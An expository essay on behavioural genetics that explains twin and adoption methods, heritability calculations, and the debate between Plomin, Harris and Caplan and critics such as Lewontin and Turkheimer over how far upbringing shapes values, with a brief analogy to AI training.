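# What behavioural genetics shows about how far upbringing and training can shape values

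## How twin and adoption studies separate inheritance from upbringing

Behavioural genetics studies why individuals differ in how they think, feel and act, and especially how much of the difference is associated with their genes and how much with their surroundings. Most of its evidence on humans comes from twins, adopted children and their relatives. Researchers have used that evidence mainly to study intelligence, personality and mental illness, but a smaller body of work covers values, such as how much a person cares about tradition, status or the welfare of strangers.

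Ordinary families cannot show what happens when a child's inherited leanings conflict with the values of the people raising the child, because the same two parents usually supply both the genes and the upbringing. A devout couple with a devout daughter may have taught her devotion, passed on a temperament that takes to it, or both. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, note that many studies have found that children's values resemble their parents', but that researchers have mostly ignored the possibility that genes explain part of the resemblance. Twin and adoption studies separate the two influences by comparing relatives whose genetic overlap and upbringing vary independently. Biologists do something similar with animals when they move newborns between mothers. People who train AI systems face a similar question whenever a system enters a stage of training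 with dispositions that differ from the ones they want.

### What researchers measure as values

A value here means a lasting priority that guides choices across situations. Much of this research uses a theory of values devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs, bound up with feeling, about goals worth pursuing. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Unlike values, an attitude or a norm usually concerns a particular action or object. People also rank their values. Nearly everyone approves of both safety and freedom, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

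Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has two dimensions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of the published twin studies on values, groups their results by these two dimensions.

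Adults usually report their values in a questionnaire, but Uzefovsky and colleagues gave the seven-year-olds in their study twenty cartoon pictures on stickers. There were two pictures for each value, all showing the same character doing something that expresses it, such as helping others. Each child sorted the pictures into five categories by how important they were in his or her own life. From most to least important, the categories had to hold two, four, eight, four and two pictures, so every child's average score on the five-point scale is 3. The method therefore measures which values a child puts ahead of others, but not whether one child cares more about all of them than another child does.

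Much of the evidence comes from measures of something narrower than a value, or at least different from one, such as a political attitude. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, asked German twins and their families how far they agreed with statements such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Other researchers have used versions of the Wilson–Patterson scale (covered in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*), on which people mark where they stand on a list of contested topics. An answer to one such item rarely reflects a single value. One person might support police surveillance because they value security, another might oppose it because they value self-direction, and a third might care about both and narrowly favour one side.

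Religious measures similarly distinguish between which church someone belongs to and how religious they are. Neither is quite a value, although religious people tend to rank conservation values higher. Uzefovsky and colleagues therefore treated religiosity as a matter of how people define themselves and kept it separate from the values they measured.

Researchers study moral judgement by describing an act and asking people how wrong it is, or whether someone may harm one person to save several. The answers depend on how people read and reason about the case as well as on what they care about. Studies of antisocial conduct measure behaviour such as aggression, theft and lying, using reports from parents or teachers, or court records. Two boys who hold the same view of stealing can still steal at different rates because they differ in self-control or opportunity. Drawing a conclusion about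 values from a finding about conduct therefore requires a further argument.

### Heritability as a ratio

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences. Statisticians measure the spread of scores by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and they divide it into three parts. Friedman, Banich and Keller (2021), in *Twin studies to GWAS*, give the standard labels: A for additive genetic influences, the summed effect of many genetic variants; C for "common" or shared environment, meaning non-genetic influences that make members of a family alike; and E for non-shared environment, which covers everything else, measurement error included. Then

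heritability = A / (A + C + E).

Suppose a questionnaire asks the people of a town how much tradition matters to them, and the variance of their scores is 100. If 40 of those 100 units go with genetic differences, heritability is 0.40. This does not mean that genes produced 40 per cent of any one resident's traditionalism. Nor does the number belong to the trait for good. If life in the town became more uniform, so that the environmental part fell from 60 units to 30, heritability would rise to 40/70, or about 0.57, without any change in anybody's genes. (Whether a heritable trait can change is a separate matter.)

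Because the ratio concerns only differences, it leaves out whatever a whole species has in common. *Heritability* gives the example of the number of arms a person has, which has low heritability even though genes build arms, because almost everyone has two and the exceptions come mostly from accidents. Similarly, if every human inherited a moral capacity in the same form, a twin study would not detect it, even if it were wholly genetic. The ratio also leaves out the average level of a trait. If every resident of the town came to care less about tradition by the same amount, none of the variances would change.

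### The twin formulas

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds of twin normally grow up together, at the same age, with the same parents and in the same neighbourhood. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance is evidence of genetic influence.

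To turn this into numbers, rescale the scores so that the total variance is 1, and write h², c² and e² for the genetic, shared-environment and non-shared shares, which then add up to 1. Each twin's score is a genetic part plus a shared part plus a part of the twin's own. Two twins can correlate only through the parts they have in common. Identical twins have the whole genetic part in common and the whole shared part. Fraternal twins have the whole shared part but only half the genetic variance. *Genetic and Environmental Contributions to Facial Morphological Variation*, a study of the shape of twins' faces, writes this as

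r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c².

There are two equations and two unknowns. Subtract the fraternal correlation from the identical one and the shared environment cancels, which leaves ½h². Doubling that gives the heritability, and the rest follows by substitution. In *Worldwide Well-Being* the results appear under their usual name, Falconer's equations:

h² = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

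c² = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

e² = 1 − r(identical).

The correlation between twins' scores equals the share of variance that comes from what the twins have in common, so researchers don't square it. Squaring a correlation to get "variance explained" is for cases where one variable is used to predict another. Here, both scores depend on something the twins share.

Suppose identical twins correlate 0.50 on some measure of values and fraternal twins correlate 0.30. Heritability is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, and shared environment is 2 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. The remainder, 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, is non-shared environment. As a check, heritability plus shared environment gives the identical twins' correlation, 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, and half the heritability plus shared environment gives the fraternal twins' correlation, 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

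With the identical-twin correlation still at 0.50, the estimates depend on the fraternal one. If fraternal twins also correlated 0.50, heritability would be zero and shared environment would account for half the variance, because identical twins' greater genetic similarity would have made no difference. If they correlated 0.25, half the identical figure, shared environment would be zero and heritability 0.50. At 0.20, the formula gives a shared environment of −0.10, which is impossible for a share of variance. Researchers take such a result as a sign that genetic variants act in combination, so that halving the genes two people share reduces their resemblance by more than half.

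The formulas hold only under four conditions. Shared surroundings must make identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree, the twins' parents must not tend to resemble each other on the trait, genetic effects must add together rather than interact, and genes and environments must vary independently.

### What "non-shared environment" contains

"Shared environment" means the environmental influences that make siblings who grow up together more alike, and "non-shared environment" means those that don't. Either can include what parents do and what happens outside the home.

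A mother might demand obedience from her elder son and let the younger one argue. If, as a result, one son comes to prize conformity and the other independence, her parenting has had a large effect on both, but it has made them less alike, so it adds nothing to the correlation between brothers. Treating identical twins this differently would lower their correlation. Since non-shared environment is calculated as 1 minus the identical-twin correlation, her influence would be counted there. A twin study could therefore report a shared environment of zero for a value that parents had strongly shaped in each child, provided they shaped it differently.

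An event that siblings go through together can count as nonshared environment if it affects them differently. Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, gives the example of divorce, which may affect each child differently. If twins have the same friends and those friends make them more alike, that influence counts as shared environment, even though their parents played no part in it.

Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist who helped to name non-shared environment, sets out what researchers must find to show that unequal parenting makes siblings differ. They must find that parents treat siblings differently, that this difference goes with a difference in how the siblings turn out, and that the link survives controlling for genes, because parents may simply be reacting to genetic differences between their children. Comparing identical twins solves the last problem. For symptoms of mental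 illness, the subject of most of this research, Plomin reports that differences in parenting and other measured experiences account for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance, while non-shared environment as a whole accounts for about half. The rest of that half may come from many tiny events, chance in how the brain develops, or private interpretations of the same experience.

Some of the estimated effect of non-shared environment is measurement error. If a person ticks a different box on a bad day, that lowers the correlation between twins just as a real difference would. In the study of faces, the researchers knew that their scanning and measuring errors together came to about 6 per cent, and could subtract that from the non-shared share. Values are harder to measure than faces. Kandler and colleagues measured authoritarianism with four questions, and the answers were only moderately consistent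 with one another (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). With a scale that short, a good part of the non-shared estimate is likely to be noise.

### How genes and surroundings come to go together

People with certain genes are more likely than others to encounter, provoke or choose certain environments, which is called gene–environment correlation. Plomin (2014), in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*, traces the usual division of these correlations into three kinds to a 1977 paper he wrote with John DeFries and John Loehlin.

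Passive correlation arises without the child doing anything, because the same parents provide both the genes and the upbringing. Parents with an inherited leaning towards order and authority pass on some of the relevant genes and also run a strict household. *Towards a deeper understanding of nature and nurture* describes the same pattern for hostility: genes that make a parent hostile may also contribute to bad conduct in the child, so an observer who sees only the parent's hostility and the child's conduct will overestimate how much the hostility causes the conduct.

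In evocative correlation, a child's inherited traits draw responses from other people. A cautious, rule-abiding girl gets praise for being responsible, her teachers put her in charge of things, and she comes to value duty more than she otherwise would. Researchers can measure this in twin studies by treating the parent's behaviour towards each child as the trait. If parents treat identical twins more alike than they treat fraternal twins, the children's genes must be affecting the parenting. Maravilla, Lyding and colleagues (2026), in *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, filmed a parent, nearly always the mother, sitting between her twins and teaching them a card game. Coders scored her behaviour towards each twin. The heritability of intrusive behaviour, which here reflects the children's genes, was 0.51. For hostility, it was 0.34 towards girls and 0.06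 towards boys.

Active correlation consists of choosing. Kandler and colleagues give the case of conservative young adults who pick news sources and circles of friends that welcome the views they already lean towards. They expected choices like these to matter more as people leave home, and passive correlation to matter less. (Their own data, on twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, did not show that decline.)

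Identical twins provoke more similar reactions and choose more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do, so the twin formulas count the effects of evocative and active correlation mostly as heritability. Heritability by definition includes every route from genetic differences to differences in the trait, even those that run through teachers, friends and newspapers, so this is less of an error than it looks. The cautious girl's genes started a process in which she learned from praise, and a twin study would count the outcome as genetic. The formulas count passive correlation as shared environment. Twins of either kind get the same home from the same parents, so the overlap between the parents' genes and the home they provide raises both twin correlations by the same amount.

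The difference between these routes matters to anyone who hopes to alter an outcome. In the 1977 paper, Loehlin wrote that changing behaviour by changing parents' attitudes "is a decidedly different proposition from tinkering with the ribosomes", the parts of the cell that build proteins.

### What adoption adds

Adoption breaks the passive link between genes and upbringing, because one couple supplies the genes and another the home. Balbona, Kim and Keller (2022) explain in *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* that adopted children's resemblance to their biological parents reflects genes, while their resemblance to their adoptive parents reflects environment. Adoptive siblings share a home but no recent ancestors, so the correlation between them estimates the effect of the shared environment directly, without subtracting one correlation from another.

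The value from the worked example, with a heritability of 0.40 and a shared environment of 0.10, shows what each comparison ought to yield.

| Pair | What they have in common | Expected correlation | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological parent and child adopted away | Half the relevant genes | 0.20 | Little contact after birth; no lasting effect of the womb; the same genes matter at both ages |
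| Adoptive parent and child | The home | Between 0 and about 0.32 | No matching of children to similar parents |
| Unrelated children in one adoptive home | The home | 0.10 | No matching; adoptive homes vary as much as others |
| Biological siblings in one home | The home and half the relevant genes | 0.30 | Siblings share as much environment as twins do |

The correlation between adoptive parents and their children reflects only those features of the home that go with the parent's own score. Parents who are not ambitious themselves may still drive their children hard, which would make two adopted siblings alike without making either resemble the parents. If instead the parents' own values are the only thing in the home that matters, the correlation between parent and child is the square root of the sibling correlation of 0.10, or about 0.32. It is higher than the sibling correlation because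 siblings resemble each other only through the parent, so their correlation is the product of two parent-child correlations (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10). A modest correlation between adoptive siblings is therefore compatible with a noticeable resemblance between parents and the children they adopt.

Adoption studies can also help explain why antisocial behaviour is more common among children in poor neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood may be the cause, or parents may pass on genes that influence both where they live and how their children behave, which is called passive gene-environment correlation. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors* sets out what each explanation predicts. If the environment is the whole cause, the association should be about as strong in adoptive families as in biological ones. If passive correlation is the whole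 cause, the association should appear only in biological families. If both contribute, it should appear in both groups and be stronger in biological families.

Adoption studies can separate inheritance from upbringing cleanly only if the birth parents give the child genes but no environment. A child who lives with them for two years has also been brought up by them. In the American adoption project behind *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors*, children moved to their new homes six days after birth on average. Even so, some birth parents stayed in touch, and the researchers had to allow for how open each adoption was. Early placement also can't remove prenatal influences, because the biological mother provides the environment before birth as well as genes. Balbona and colleagues regard this as a particular problem for traits related to mental health. They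 also note that adoptive homes cover a narrower range than homes in general. If nearly all adoptive parents are stable and reasonably well off, comparing them can reveal little about what severe neglect does to a child.

Geneticists have recently found a way to approximate an adoption study using ordinary families. A parent passes on only half of his or her genetic variants to a child, so the other half cannot affect the child through inheritance. If those untransmitted variants still predict how the child turns out, the likeliest explanation is that they influenced the parent, who then influenced the child, as an adoptive parent's genes might. Balbona and colleagues describe a study by Kong and others that applied this method to years of schooling in about 22,000 Icelandic families. The method can give misleading results when partners resemble each other, because the variants a parent did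 not pass on may then be correlated with the ones the child received.

### Cross-fostering, with and without random assignment

Cross-fostering means moving young to carers who are not their biological parents, to separate inheritance from rearing. In animals, the researcher controls the move. *The Double Pedigree* describes one version for two groups of animals with different habits. The researcher leaves half of each brood in its own nest, where genes and rearing come from the same parents, and moves the other half to a nest in the other group as early in life as possible, so that full siblings grow up under contrasting carers. Rearing explains the habit if the moved young take after the foster group, and inheritance explains it if they take after the siblings they left behind.

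Human adoption resembles cross-fostering, except that children are not assigned to homes at random. Birth parents who give up a child differ from other parents, agencies screen the families who apply, and an agency may place the child of educated parents with an educated couple. This last practice, selective placement, is the most serious of these problems because it makes children genetically similar to the people who raise them, so some genetic resemblance is mistaken for the effect of the home. An agency that matches on education may also unintentionally match on personality.

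A few arrangements come closer to an experiment. Sacerdote, in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment*, studied Korean American adoptees whose agency assigned them to families in the order that applications came in, regardless of the child's inherited traits. Assignment was therefore close to random, though only among families that had applied and qualified. In embryo donation, the woman who carries and raises the child is not its genetic mother. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research* calls this a cross-fostering design too, and it lets researchers separate the effects of the womb from those of genes, which ordinary adoption does not.

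### Terms for the learner's side

Because variances describe a population, they do not show how one child or animal comes to want what it wants. A few terms from the study of learning are useful for describing that process.

A learner's prior is the set of dispositions it brings to a given stage of training before that stage begins. For a newborn, the prior is whatever genes and the womb have produced. For a child adopted at six it also includes six years of experience, so "prior" and "inherited" do not mean the same thing. (Statisticians use the word for a belief held before seeing the evidence, which is a related idea.)

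A reward is an experience that makes a learner more likely to repeat what led to it. The reward function is the mechanism that determines which experiences are rewarding. In a child, it lies in the nervous system, which makes sugar pleasant from birth and makes most children enjoy a parent's approval. In an AI system, it may be a program that scores the system's answers. A father can decide when to praise his son, but he has much less influence over whether the boy enjoys the praise, because that depends on the boy's reward function.

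Shaping means changing behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a target. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn in a full circle first gives it grain for a slight turn of the head, then only for a quarter turn, then only for a half. Parents do something similar when they praise a small child for letting go of a toy for a moment, and later only for handing it over. Shaping can change what a child does without giving the child a value, as when the child shares toys only while a parent is watching.

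## The case that inherited dispositions outlast upbringing

A child who shares toys only while a parent is watching has learned a habit for one setting. Some prominent writers on behavioural genetics think much of what parents teach is similarly limited. They think parents can influence how children behave at home, but that by adulthood the differences between people mostly reflect their genes and many experiences that no parent planned. The best-known defenders of this view are Robert Plomin; Judith Rich Harris, an American writer on child development; and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University.

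### Turkheimer's three laws

All three start from a pattern that runs through the results of twin and adoption studies. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, condensed it in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000):

1. All human behavioural traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes have.
3. Genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behavioural traits unexplained.

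In the notation of the twin formulas, h² is above zero for every trait, c² is smaller than h², and e² is large, often around half. Turkheimer meant the laws to summarise nearly unanimous results and did not try to defend them against every exception. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the pattern more starkly, in a version Caplan quotes with approval on the blog Econlib: "Genes 50 percent, Shared Environment 0 percent, Unique Environment 50 percent." Pinker added that a charitable reader could raise the family's share to as much as 10 per cent.

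Turkheimer draws much weaker conclusions from his own laws. He considers "genes matter, families do not" an oversimplification at best. When he calls a trait heritable, he means only that people who are more alike genetically end up more alike in that trait, by whatever route. In a later post, *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, he gives the example of dog ownership, which is heritable, but that doesn't mean there are genes for keeping a dog.

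Turkheimer's main argument is that the total effect of genes is easier to measure than the total effect of the environment. Researchers can estimate the genetic total by subtracting the correlation for fraternal twins from the correlation for identical twins and doubling the result, without knowing how any of the genes work. To do the same for the environment, they would need some pairs of people who had lived through exactly the same events and other pairs who shared a random half of their experiences. No such pairs exist, so researchers have to guess which features of a home matter and measure them one at a time. Turkheimer concludes that this difference is largely why genes seem to matter more than upbringing.

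He does accept that depression in the children of depressed mothers is no longer, by itself, good evidence that living with a depressed mother caused it.

### How a parent's influence could fade

The defenders begin their explanation by accepting that parents have power over children's conduct. Plomin (2019), in his *Afterword to the paperback edition* of *Blueprint*, agrees that parents can and should set limits on aggression, but argues that controlling a child's behaviour does not change the child's personality. He writes that a school with zero tolerance of bullying can stop it on the school grounds, but the bullies are no different once they get away from the rules. Caplan (2011), in an excerpt from *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*, describes sending his sons to the "naughty corner". They apologise, behave better for a few hours, days or weeks, and then end up back in the corner.

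Good behaviour learned at home may not carry over to other places. Harris (1995), in *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, argues that children learn separately how to act at home and elsewhere, because different behaviour works in each place. She cites experiments in which babies learned to kick one foot to make a mobile move. Six-month-olds remembered this for as long as two weeks if their surroundings stayed the same. But if the experimenters changed the colours of the cloth around the playpen, the babies stared at the mobile a day later as though they had never seen it. Her clearest example is the daughter of immigrants, who speaks one language with her parents and another with her friends, and switches easily between them.

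Children also influence their parents. Plomin (2018) notes in *Why DNA may matter more than parenting* that parents read to children who like it, and that a child who wants to play an instrument will badger their parents until it happens. In a Quillette essay, *What does genetic research tell us about equal opportunity and meritocracy* (2018), he says the most important kind of gene–environment correlation is active, in which people choose and create surroundings that suit their dispositions.

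People have more freedom to follow their inherited dispositions after they leave home. Suppose devout parents adopt a boy with little inherited taste for ritual. At twelve he goes to church every week because they take him. At twenty he lives in another city and has friends who play football on Sunday mornings. By forty he is about as observant as his biological relatives. His adoptive sister, who always liked the services, joins a congregation and marries someone she met there. If many families follow this pattern, adoptive siblings become less alike as they age, while identical twins stay similar because they tend to make similar choices. Shared environment then explains less of the variation in religious observance and heritability rises, although nobody's genes have changed.

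Caplan compares children to plastic that flexes under pressure and "pops back to its original shape once the pressure is released". The clearest example is intelligence. By Plomin's account, in childhood shared environment explains less than a third as much of the variance in intelligence as genes do, and its influence disappears after adolescence. For other traits, the share of variance explained by family can shrink without anyone popping back. If jobs, marriages and illnesses add new differences between adults, the family's part becomes a smaller fraction of a larger total even if its size stays the same. Popping back also depends on having choices. In a village where everyone attends church, someone who would have stopped elsewhere might have kept going, and perhaps come to care about it.

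Plomin's boldest claim, in Scientific American's *In the Nature–Nurture War, Nature Wins*, is that we "would essentially be the same person" if a different family had adopted us at birth. His afterword says more exactly that you would be as similar to your present self as identical twins are to each other. That still leaves room for large differences in personality. Harris reports that identical twins' scores on personality tests seldom correlate above 0.50, and that measurement error makes up about 20 per cent of the variance in these tests. Correcting for the error raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63.

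### Harris's peer groups

Harris agrees that parents have little lasting effect on personality, but she attributes more influence to the rest of the environment than Plomin does. She argues that children take their standards from the groups they identify with. She claims that they would become the same sort of adults if we left them in their homes, schools, neighbourhoods and cultural groups but "switched all the parents around".

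Some of Harris's best evidence concerns language. In the late 1800s, labourers from many countries came to work on Hawaii's sugar plantations and communicated in a pidgin, a rudimentary language without articles or a standard word order. Between 1900 and 1920 their children turned it into a full language, although the parents tried hard to keep their ancestral languages alive. Even a linguist could not tell from the children's speech where their parents had come from. Harris also cites the Robbers Cave experiment as evidence about standards of conduct. Researchers randomly divided eleven-year-old boys at a summer camp into two groups, and one group, the Eagles, decided without any adult involvement to give up swearing because the rival Rattlers swore all the time.

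However, accents and swearing are very different from lasting priorities. Twins are also a problem for the theory. They are the same age and usually attend the same school, so if peer groups strongly shaped personality, much of the effect should appear as shared environment. Harris has a possible answer, since groups also push members into different roles, such as leader or clown. But a theory that predicts both similarity and difference is hard to test. In an interview, *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, she conceded that her theory of personality development was "still largely untested".

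### Religious and political beliefs

Beliefs are closer to values than personality is, and they fit the pattern less well. Plomin calls religious and political beliefs the only exception among hundreds of traits, with shared environment accounting for "only 20 per cent" of the variance. That effect is bigger than it sounds, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores spread, is the square root of the variance, and the square root of 0.20 is about 0.45. If a home is one standard deviation above average in whatever makes children conservative, its children should on average be 0.45 standard deviations more conservative.

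Caplan also grants, in Bet On It's *Genetic Determinism vs. Parental Irrelevantism*, that parents have big effects on religious affiliation and political party. But in a post on Econlib (2011) he calls the effect on religion superficial, because parents strongly affect which religion people say they belong to but have little long-run effect on how religious they are or how much they practise. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What can parents influence?* (2011), replied that this was false "at many commonly available margins", and pointed to the children of Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Jews. His example does not settle the matter, because Orthodox parents usually give their children both their genes and their upbringing.

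Defenders cite *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) as evidence that parents' political influence fades. The researchers followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of shared environment, including what parents taught, grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life.

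The explanation predicts that order, but the adult twins were different people from the teenagers and had grown up in earlier decades, so some of the contrast could reflect when people were born. Young people who leave home may also differ from those who stay. Later results are mixed. Hufer and colleagues, who asked German twins how close they felt to various parties, found that genetic effects grew with age and that the small influence of shared environment tended to decline. But Kandler and colleagues found no such decline in their German twin families. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, a study of 394 adoptive and biological families with offspring over 30, found that for most of the attitudes it covered, transmission from parents was partly non-genetic.

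### Caplan's advice and the limits of the claim

Caplan's practical conclusion is that parents can relax. Children would turn out about the same, he argues, whether their parents took a big break or redoubled their efforts, so parents can drop the activities that make everyone miserable. Having children would then cost them less, and many might want more of them. Children will be fine, in his view, with any parenting style that "passes the laugh test", a line that *The Economist* quoted and Caplan (2014) reproduced on his blog. Plomin similarly urges parents to enjoy the relationship and stop trying to mould the child. (The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has used the same evidence against a theory of how people learn their values.)

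Harris also argued from history. In an interview with Scientific American, she said that parents had come to hit their children less and praise them more, yet today's adults were no less aggressive and no happier than their grandparents. Unlike the twin evidence, this argument concerns the average of a population. It is weak evidence because much else changed over the same decades, and there is no comparison group of similar families who kept raising children the old way.

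All three writers limit their claims to ordinary homes. Harris writes of "the range of families that have been studied", and Caplan of "vaguely normal, First World families". Caplan also accepts that adoption studies mostly compare nice middle-class homes with each other. Plomin excludes severe abuse and neglect, which can be devastating but are too rare to explain much of the variance. Suppose one child in a hundred suffers abuse that lowers their concern for others by one standard deviation. That adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or about 1 per cent, to the variance. This effect would barely show up in a twin study, however badly the abuse harmed those children.

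Cowen suspected that the range was even narrower. He argued that most parents are conformists, so these studies compare people who do much the same thing. He thought growing up among the Amish probably does matter, even after allowing for genes. Caplan agreed that this was an important limitation for anyone thinking of joining the Amish. But he pointed out that ordinary parenting styles look very different, and that the only reason to call them equivalent is the twin and adoption evidence. Plomin insists that saying parents "don't make a difference" does not mean they "can't". He thinks extremely authoritarian parents might well push a child into becoming a musician or a scholar, though with some downsides.

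### Whether parents' influence hides in the non-shared part

Critics also object that the defenders misread the small figures for shared environment. *There Is No Nature–Nurture War*, in Scientific American, argues against Plomin that families may affect each sibling even if they do little to make siblings similar.

Harris had anticipated the objection. She began with a 1983 review by Eleanor Maccoby and John Martin, who reasoned that either parents' behaviour has no effect or the parts that work must differ greatly between children in the same family. Harris argued against the second possibility. Parents often treat children differently because the children already differ genetically, and twin studies count the results mostly as heritability. Such reactions therefore cannot explain why identical twins differ. Birth order offers a test of differences in treatment that start with the parents,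 because firstborn and second-born children do not differ genetically in any systematic way. In research Harris cites, two thirds of American and British mothers admitted loving one child more, and at least 80 per cent of those mothers felt more affection for the younger. Yet birth order has no consistent effect on adult personality.

This test can detect only effects that run the same way in most families. If being the favourite makes some children confident and others complacent, the average effect could be zero. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, a later reply to a critic, Harris wrote more cautiously that current data could not rule out zero long-term effects of parenting.

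Direct searches for such effects have found little. Turkheimer and a colleague reviewed 43 studies and found that measured differences between siblings' experiences typically accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance. Plomin reports a similar result for symptoms of mental illness. Turkheimer expects the small effects that researchers do find to vary unpredictably between studies.

Plomin and Turkheimer interpret this failure differently. Plomin thinks that the missing influences are largely random and that people recover from them. Turkheimer thinks that all kinds of events, including those siblings share, have real effects, but that each effect depends on so much else in a child's life that no general rule emerges. He therefore sees no reason to conclude that families are causally unimportant.

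Differential treatment does less to explain a low shared-environment estimate when parents want to pass on the same value to all their children. A mother might want both her sons to be honest, and reason with one but be strict with the other. If both methods work, both sons end up more honest than they would have been in most other homes, and a twin study would count her influence as shared environment. It would count as non-shared only to the extent that it made the boys differ. If parenting explains 20 per cent of the variance in honesty and the quality of parenting that two siblings receive correlates 0.5, shared environment accounts for 10 per cent. If the correlation is 0.2, it accounts for 4 per cent, which few studies could distinguish from zero. An estimate near zero is therefore compatible with parents affecting their children a good deal, but it is hard to reconcile with some parents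 being much better than others at steering all their children towards a chosen value.

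## The case that heritability does not limit how far values can move

All of that evidence comes from what parents already do. If few of them are much better than the rest at passing on a chosen value, that may be because the value is hard to teach, or because nobody in the sample tried anything very different. An older criticism is that twin and adoption studies cannot distinguish these explanations. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 essay reprinted as Lewontin (2006), the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the idea that a trait's heritability tells us how well an intervention could change it. His main target was the argument that, because IQ is highly heritable, extra spending on education for low-scoring groups would achieve little.

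### Dividing variance is not the same as finding causes

Heritability can only describe differences between people, because genes and upbringing do not make separate contributions that can be added up within one person. Lewontin illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by weighing the mortar against the bricks.

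Even a correct account of those differences can leave their causes unclear. Suppose researchers find that shared environment explains almost none of the variance in some value. The homes they studied may have been nearly identical in everything that could influence that value, or they may have differed a great deal with no effect on the children. The estimate would be the same in both cases, but a parent or a government would draw opposite conclusions from them.

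### The norm of reaction

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of how each genotype turns out in each environment. In an invented example for values, half the children in a country inherit a pliable temperament and come to care about whatever the people around them care about. The other half inherit an independent temperament and turn out the same in every environment. The numbers are scores out of 100 for how much they care about tradition as adults.

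| Temperament | Raised in a village | Raised in a town | Raised in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Independent | 55 | 55 | 55 |

If every family lived in a village, temperament would account for all the differences in values, so heritability would be 1.0 and the pliable children would look like born traditionalists. If every family lived in a city, heritability would again be 1.0, but the same children would look like born rebels. With half the families in villages and half in cities, the twin formulas would give a heritability of 0.50 and a shared environment of 0.50, even though neither temperament makes people more traditional on average. *Heritability* makes a similar point with an invented case of conformist and iconoclastic children, in which the direction of the genes' effect depends entirely on the home, yet a simple twin study would count the whole effect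 as genetic.

Making everyone's surroundings the same can even increase the differences between people. Suppose eight families in ten live in towns, one in a village and one in a city. The variance of the scores is then 22.5, but it would rise to about 56 if they all moved to villages. Lewontin used cases like this to reject a common definition of genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were constant. That definition works only if the lines on the graph are parallel, that is, if a change of surroundings affects every genotype equally.

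A trait can still change when the lines are parallel. Suppose the independent children scored 60, 45 and 30 in the three places, always 10 points below the pliable ones. If everyone moved from villages to cities, every child would score 30 points lower. Heritability would be 1.0 both before and after the move, but the average would have fallen by three times the gap between the temperaments.

Lewontin's best-known illustration works the same way. Sesardic (2000), a philosopher who rejects much of Lewontin's case, recounts it in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from one genetically mixed sample and plants one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. The soil is uniform within each plot, so differences between plants in the same plot are entirely genetic, while the difference between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

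Phenylketonuria is a real example. People with this condition inherit an inability to process phenylalanine, a substance found in ordinary food, and can develop severe intellectual disability as a result. As Block (1995) explains in *How heritability misleads about race*, a diet low in phenylalanine prevents the disability without changing the genes. Block also notes that average IQ in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, despite the high heritability of IQ.

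It is hard to say how often the lines are parallel in real life. Lewontin drew on an experiment in which researchers raised fruit-fly larvae of many genotypes at three temperatures. Most genotypes survived better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines crossed repeatedly. Researchers cannot do this with people, because they cannot raise the same person in a range of environments. There is some evidence that human traits behave more simply. *Heritability* cites a 2020 adoption study by Halpern-Manners and colleagues, in which parents' genetic and environmental effects on their children's education simply added together. But education is not a value, and adoptive homes cover a limited range of environments. Crossing lines mainly make it harder to predict the results of trying to change a population's values, since the average can move whether or not the lines cross.

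### Genes that work through other people

A genetic effect can also depend on how a society treats people. The sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues gave the standard example in 1972, which Lynch and Bourrat (2017) quote in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*. If a nation refuses to send red-haired children to school, those children will read badly. Identical twins will almost always both attend school or both be kept out, while sometimes only one fraternal twin will attend, so a twin study will find that reading ability is heritable. A search for "reading genes" will find the genes for red hair. If the nation then opens its schools to everyone, the link between red hair and reading will disappear without any change in the children's genes.

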